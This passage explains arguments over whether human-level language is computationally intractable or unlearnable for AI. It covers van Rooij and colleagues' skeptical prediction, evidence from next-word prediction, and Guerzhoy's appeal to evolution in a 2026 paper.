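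Van Rooij and colleagues also predicted that any AI that developers produce in practice will fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, and wrote that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. But writing is human behavior, and a language model choosing among 50,000 pieces of words predicts the next one correctly far more often than the 0.002% expected by chance, even in documents thousands of words long. This result contradicts the prediction, although no experiment can refute a theorem about what happens as situations become ever more complex. Models still make errors that people would not, but these errors support only the weaker claim that learning from human data has not yet produced fully human-like behavior.

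### What evolution implies

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy cites the existence of people as evidence against the idea that producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process. If it were intractable, either the standard assumption about hard problems would be false, or human language would have arisen through an extraordinarily unlikely accident. Evolution also produced people without examples of human behavior to imitate or a teacher to set tasks.

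The argument does not work against someone who thinks that human thought is not a physical process. It also does not show that anyone could supply enough computation to repeat the process, as Clune acknowledged about his own appeal to evolution. It makes it much harder to defend the claim that neither route could ever work, but leaves open how much time, data and computing power either would need.

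Guerzhoy found that many skeptical arguments about language models are about learnability, even when they seem to be about a more absolute limit. The skeptics accept that a suitable program could exist and run, but doubt that a model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, it will probably happen before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.
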